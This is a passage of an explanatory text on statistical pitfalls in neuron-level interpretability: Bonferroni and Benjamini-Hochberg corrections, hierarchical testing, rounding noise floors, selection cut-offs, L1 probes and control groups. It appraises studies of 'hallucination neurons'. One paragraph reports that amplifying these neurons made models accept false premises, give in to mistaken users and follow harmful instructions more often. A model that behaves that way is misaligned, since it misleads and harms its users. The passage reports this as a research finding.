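The Bonferroni correction, the strictest common correction for multiple tests, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. This keeps the probability of at least one false positive, known as the family-wise error rate, at or below 5%. For 250,880 neurons, the threshold becomes 0.0000002. A permutation test would need about 5 million shuffles per neuron to reach a p-value that low, and many real effects would not reach it.

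A milder approach is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the accepted results. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of m tests from lowest to highest and compares the one at rank k with 0.05 · k/m. It finds the last p-value that is within its limit and accepts that result and all those before it. Here is an example with five neurons:

| Rank | p-value | Limit |
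|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.041 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.05 |

The procedure accepts the first three neurons. The Bonferroni correction would accept only the first, and testing without any correction would accept four.

Such corrections need accurate p-values. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained 60 classifiers to predict from neurons' activity whether a language model's answer was false. They tested each classifier with 20 shuffles and report that 57 were still significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. With the formula above, the smallest p-value that 20 shuffles can give is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the correction would leave either none of the 60 classifiers significant or at least 58. They must therefore have calculated the p-values differently, perhaps in a way that allows 0.

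### Hierarchical testing

Neurons with similar activations cause a further problem, because a test may be able to detect them as a group but not one by one. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) presents a method for this case, CUTTIE, which works down from a whole layer to single neurons:

1. On one set of inputs, sort the layer's neurons into a tree of clusters, so that neurons with strongly correlated scores are close together.
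2. On another set, test whether the whole layer contains information about the target.
3. If it does, split it into its two main clusters and test whether each contains information that the rest of the layer lacks.
4. Continue down every branch until a test fails or only a single neuron is left.

A cluster with |C| of the layer's M neurons passes if its p-value is at most 0.05 · |C|/M. In a layer of 32 neurons, the limit is 5% for the whole layer, 1.25% for a cluster of eight and 0.16% for a single neuron. This rule keeps the family-wise error rate for the whole tree at 5%, provided that the individual tests are valid.

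The method kept close to this rate in simulations with 32 neurons, each detecting a different DNA pattern. Only 16 of the patterns affected the target. Even with this number known in advance, selecting the 16 neurons with the highest average activation included a wrong neuron in almost every simulation and found only about half of the right ones. When two patterns nearly always occurred together, CUTTIE needed at least 2,000 inputs to detect their neurons separately, but 200 were enough to detect the pair.

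In the four-neuron example network, h₁, h₂ and h₄ always have the same activation, so none of them adds information about c beyond what the other two provide. The method would find that the three contain information as a cluster, but it could not distinguish between them, so it could not exclude h₄.

### Effects below the noise floor

Rounding is another source of error. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Running the same calculation twice gives the same rounded result, so repetition doesn't reveal the error. Mishra therefore measured how much the loss changed after a sham alteration no larger than a rounding error, which gave a noise floor of 0.0001. On the model's written reasoning about school maths problems, the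 median effect of a single neuron on the loss was 0.000024, about a quarter of the noise floor.

Mishra also scored neurons on two separate halves of the data and computed the rank correlation between the two sets of scores, called the split-half reliability. Random scores would give a correlation of about 0.

| Neurons altered together | Split-half reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 |
| 3 | −0.37 |
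| 30 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.78 |

For larger groups, the estimated reliability stayed above 0.8. The negative value for groups of three suggests that the reliability estimates are noisy. Mishra concludes that researchers should score only groups of about 100 or more neurons, rather than single neurons.

The results support the narrower conclusion that most single neurons have effects too small to rank. A rank correlation gives every neuron the same weight, including the many that do almost nothing. Suppose ten of 1,000 neurons have large effects that are the same in both halves, and the other 990 scores are noise. The split-half reliability would be only about 0.03, even though both halves identify the same top ten. Averaging the loss over all the reasoning tokens also dilutes any effect a neuron has on just a few of them. On narrower tasks, single neurons can have large effects. For example,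 Arora and colleagues switched a model's answer by changing one neuron.

Mishra also claims that the effects of single neurons cancel out. For each of 50 groups of 100 neurons, Mishra compared the effect of removing the whole group with the sum of the effects of removing each neuron separately. The sum was negative for all 50 groups, as if removing each neuron improved the predictions slightly. But removing the whole group made them worse in 45 cases. The group's effect was typically about a tenth the size of the sum.

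Each of these separate effects is typically below the noise floor, so their sum may be mostly error. Independent rounding errors would make the sum positive about as often as negative, so the chance of 50 negative sums in a row would be about one in 10¹⁵. A shared error could explain the pattern, however. Each effect is the loss with a neuron altered minus the loss of the unaltered model. If all 100 subtractions use the same unaltered run, and rounding makes that run's loss too high by 0.00002, then every effect is too low by 0.00002 and their sum is too low by 0.002. The group's effect involves only one subtraction, so it is too low by only 0.00002. An error a fifth the size of the noise floor could therefore produce negative sums in every group without any cancellation.

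It is also unclear how Mishra measured the separate effects. The paper describes them as ablations, but its limitations section says the neurons were scored by attribution patching, the gradient method. Gradient estimates for single neurons always add up to the gradient estimate for the group. If Mishra used these estimates, a sum with the wrong sign would show that the estimate is inaccurate, not that real effects cancel. Repeating the ablations in a more precise number format would help settle the question.

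Unreliable effects also weaken any correlation with another statistic:

measured correlation ≈ true correlation · √(reliability of one · reliability of the other)

Basavaraj and Kumar (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, removed part of the output of one attention head at a time and measured the change in loss. The split-half reliability of these effects was 0.80 in GPT-2, 0.53 in Pythia-410M and 0.42 in Pythia-160M. A statistic computed from the heads' outputs alone had a reliability above 0.99 in all three models. With the reliabilities found in Pythia-160M, even a perfect correlation between the statistic and the effects would be measured as about 0.65. A weak correlation between a neuron's selectivity and its causal effect could therefore be partly due to noise in the measured effects.

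### Where to draw the line

Once they have scores, researchers need a cut-off. Each of the usual choices makes an assumption about the neurons it is supposed to find.

| Cut-off | What it keeps | What it presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| Top k | The k highest-scoring neurons | The number of relevant neurons is known |
| Percentile | A fixed share of all neurons | Relevant neurons make up that share of the model |
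| Share of the maximum | Neurons that score at least, say, 30% of the highest score | The highest score is accurate and not an outlier |
| Non-zero probe weight | Neurons that a simple classifier relies on | The classifier had no equally good alternatives |

The first three always select something, even if every score is noise. A cut-off set as a share of the maximum also makes the selection depend on the highest-scoring neuron. With scores of 10, 4, 3.5 and 1, a cut-off at 30% of the maximum keeps three neurons. If the highest score were 20 and the others stayed the same, it would keep only one.

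A percentile threshold selects more neurons in a larger model. Zhao and colleagues used the top 0.5% in their study of models that judge cognitive impairment from speech, which was 2,652 neurons in Kimi-Audio and 23,592 in the larger Qwen3-Omni-30B. They then tried other percentages for eight of their sets. Most larger sets had larger effects, but one set in Kimi-Audio was an exception. Setting the top 0.1% of neurons to zero reversed 58% of the model's correct "healthy" answers, compared with 88% for the top 0.5% and only 35% for the top 1%. The neurons ranked between 0.5% and 1% evidently counteracted the others, so a researcher who had started with 1% would have found a much weaker effect.

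The fourth cut-off comes from training a probe, a classifier that predicts some property from all the neurons' scores at once. An L1 penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of the weights' absolute values to the training loss, drives most of the weights to exactly zero. The method selects the neurons with non-zero weights.

This works badly when neurons are correlated. Suppose a probe for the example network needs a total weight of 3 on the identical neurons h₁, h₂ and h₄:

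| Weights on h₁, h₂, h₄ | L1 penalty (sum of sizes) | L2 penalty (sum of squares) |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0 | 3 | 9 |
| 0, 0, 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 |

The L1 penalty is the same however the probe splits its weight among the three neurons, so the probe may put all its weight on h₄, the only one of them that has no effect on the output. An L2 penalty favours spreading the weight evenly. If the two penalties produce very different rankings, other neurons could probably replace the selected ones in the probe.

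### Hallucination neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, used an L1 penalty to look for neurons associated with hallucinations, which are plausible but false answers. They asked six language models general-knowledge questions ten times each. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered incorrectly. They scored each neuron by its share of the MLP block's output:

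contribution of neuron i = |hᵢ| · length of vᵢ / length of (h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + hₙvₙ)

A probe then learned to recognize false answers from these scores. The "H-neurons" are the neurons with positive weights in this probe, at most 0.035% of each model's neurons. On new samples from the same dataset, TriviaQA, probes using H-neurons were right 70% to 84% of the time, compared with 56% to 68% for probes using the same number of random neurons. The H-neuron probes also did better on biomedical questions. On questions about things that don't exist, they did better in five models but worse in Llama 3.1 8B.

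Gao and colleagues also multiplied the H-neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more compliant: they accepted false premises, gave in to mistaken users and followed harmful instructions more often. Because the experiment measured compliance, it doesn't show whether the neurons cause factual errors.

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the selection in Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. Their probes selected only two to ten of 348,160 neurons. Detection worked again, with AUCs of 0.95 or more on biomedical questions, 0.74 and 0.81 on TriviaQA, and 0.61 and 0.63 on a set of web questions.

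They say this exceeds the original result on the first two datasets, but they compare two different quantities, the AUC's distance from 0.5 and the original gain in accuracy over random neurons. For Gemma 3 4B on TriviaQA, the original probe was right 77% of the time, while theirs had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on true and on false answers) of 71%.

Cavus and colleagues then altered the selected neurons and measured how often the models answered correctly.

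| Alteration | Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | MedGemma 4B, biomedical questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 48.6% |
| Selected neurons set to zero | 47.2% | 47.7% |
| Selected neurons doubled | 49.0% | 46.7% |
| Random neurons from the same layers | 48.2% | 50.4% |

They report that suppression had a significant effect "beyond random same-layer baselines", with p-values below 0.001 for Gemma and of 0.026 for MedGemma. But these p-values come from McNemar's test, which they used to compare the model with the selected neurons suppressed to the unaltered model. The test uses only the questions that exactly one of the two answered correctly, and measures whether one model got more of these right than chance would explain. It therefore shows that suppressing the selected neurons changed accuracy, but not that the change was larger than suppressing random neurons would cause.

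The accuracies in the table don't fill this gap. In Gemma, suppressing random neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, compared with 2.4 for the selected neurons, and the one-point difference is five questions in 500. In MedGemma, suppressing random neurons changed accuracy twice as much as suppressing the selected ones, by 1.8 points, but in the opposite direction. Oddly, suppressing "hallucination neurons" made the models less accurate, possibly because Cavus and colleagues also included neurons with negative weights, which are associated with correct answers.

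Their other checks show that the selected neurons are not unique. For each selected neuron in Gemma, they looked for a substitute, meaning an unselected neuron whose scores correlated above 0.7 with its own. They also made new training sets by randomly resampling the original data with replacement, and selected neurons again from each one. The bootstrap overlap is the average IoU (neurons in both selections divided by neurons in either) over pairs of these selections.

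| Questions | Neurons selected | With a substitute | Bootstrap overlap | Also top-ranked with an L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| Biomedical | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| Web | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

An overlap of 0.47 means that two selections of ten neurons share about six. Four neurons appeared in both the TriviaQA and the biomedical selections, far more than the 0.0002 expected by chance, but no neuron appeared in all three selections. A probe can evidently find a signal of hallucination using neurons that are not the only ones that carry it.

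Two other studies tested more directly whether these neurons can control hallucination. Vaddi and Vaddi set the neurons they had identified to zero in three models, using 200 questions from each of six subjects. The share of false answers rose by 0.19 percentage points, or about seven answers in 3,600, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.32). Setting random neurons to zero made no measurable difference.

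Their probes also worked poorly on new subjects, with an average AUC of 0.78 on the subject they were trained on and 0.56 on the others. But the subjects differed in the type of task, from trivia to finding flaws in computer code, so the drop doesn't show that each field of knowledge has its own hallucination neurons.

Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, made the comparison missing from Cavus and colleagues' test. In four models answering medical questions, they altered selected and random neurons and computed a confidence interval for the difference.

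| | Change in output | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons | 0.012 | 0.007 to 0.019 |
| Random neurons | 0.008 | 0.005 to 0.010 |
| Difference | 0.0042 | −0.0002 to 0.0096 |

The selected and random neurons both clearly changed the output, so either group would have looked important in a comparison with the unaltered model. The difference between the groups was not significant, but this doesn't prove that they are equivalent, since the interval includes an effect about twice as large for the selected neurons as for the random ones. Some datasets also had fewer than 50 false answers in the test, too few to detect a small effect.

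Random neurons were also nearly as good as selected ones for detection. Selected neurons gave better predictions only in groups of fewer than about 50, and by about 300 neurons, random and selected groups did equally well. When Vankadaru and colleagues selected the top 50 neurons separately at two token positions, the two sets shared almost no neurons.

### What different control groups rule out

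The simplest control group is a set of random neurons, matched to the selected ones in number and layer. If altering the random neurons has a much smaller effect, then the effect of altering the selected ones isn't just due to how many neurons were altered and in which layers.

One random group isn't enough, because random groups differ from one another. Zhao and colleagues used 20 for each selected set and calculated

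t = (effect of selected set − mean effect of controls) / (s · √(1 + 1/20))

where s is the standard deviation of the controls' effects. This asks whether the selected set stands out from other sets. The obvious alternative, comparing two sets recording by recording, asks only whether their effects differ, and any two sets of neurons will differ somewhat. When Zhao and colleagues applied such a test to random sets alone, it declared 75% to 95% of them significantly different from the rest.

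Comparison with random neurons still can't rule out that a set's effect comes from its neurons' activity levels. A method that looks for large differences in activity may favour neurons with unusual activity levels, and zeroing changes very active neurons the most. An activity-matched control group accounts for this by using neurons with similar activity, chosen without regard to class. The table shows how much five of Zhao and colleagues' sets shifted the log-odds of the answer "impaired", with each set compared with 20 activity-matched sets.

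| Model and neurons set to zero | Selected set | Activity-matched sets, mean ± s | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, "healthy" | +1.77 | −0.16 ± 0.76 | 0.030 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5, "impaired", from speech alone | −2.51 | −0.27 ± 0.95 | 0.033 |
| Kimi-Audio, "healthy", with annotated transcript | +1.60 | +0.05 ± 0.60 | 0.033 |
| Kimi-Audio, "healthy", from speech alone | +0.79 | +0.15 ± 0.41 | 0.15 |
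| Qwen3-Omni-30B, "impaired" | −0.83 | +1.60 ± 0.83 | 0.010 |

For MiniCPM, t is (−2.51 + 0.27)/(0.95 · 1.02) = −2.3. The last row has the lowest p-value but is the weakest evidence, because most of the control sets had larger effects than the selected set, in the opposite direction. Zhao and colleagues don't count that result as a success. Six of the eight sets they tested this way passed. The activity-matched sets also varied much more in their effects than random sets did, so they were a stricter control.

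Neither control shows what the neurons' effect is specific to. To find that out, researchers need content-matched inputs or tasks, which are the same in most respects but lack the property of interest. Zhao and colleagues used the same recordings but asked the models about the speaker's gender. Six of the seven sets of neurons they tested changed no answers about gender, so these sets don't disrupt every judgment about a speaker. But the models were nearly certain about gender, which makes those answers hard to change.

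They also selected neurons by properties of the recordings, such as length and speech rate, instead of by diagnosis. In Kimi-Audio, setting these neurons to zero had a much smaller effect or the opposite effect. The effects were larger in the other two models, so some of the influence of the neurons selected by diagnosis may not be specific to impairment in those models.

Mishra looked for components that matter specifically for reasoning by comparing their importance for a model's written reasoning and for a content-matched control, the same text with its words shuffled. Shuffling keeps the length and vocabulary but destroys the argument, so if a component matters as much for the shuffled text as for the original, its importance isn't specific to reasoning. Among attention heads, the ranking by the difference in importance between the two texts had a correlation of 0.51 with the ranking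 by importance alone, and both rankings selected largely the same heads.

Mishra selected MLP neurons either by their importance for reasoning text or by how much that importance exceeded their importance for similar text without reasoning. Ablating the top 1% by the first measure raised the loss on reasoning by 0.70, compared with 0.42 for the "reasoning-specific" neurons chosen by the second. Ablating random groups raised it by less than 0.1. The neurons that matter most for reasoning apparently also matter for other text, so subtracting their general importance removes some of them from the selection.
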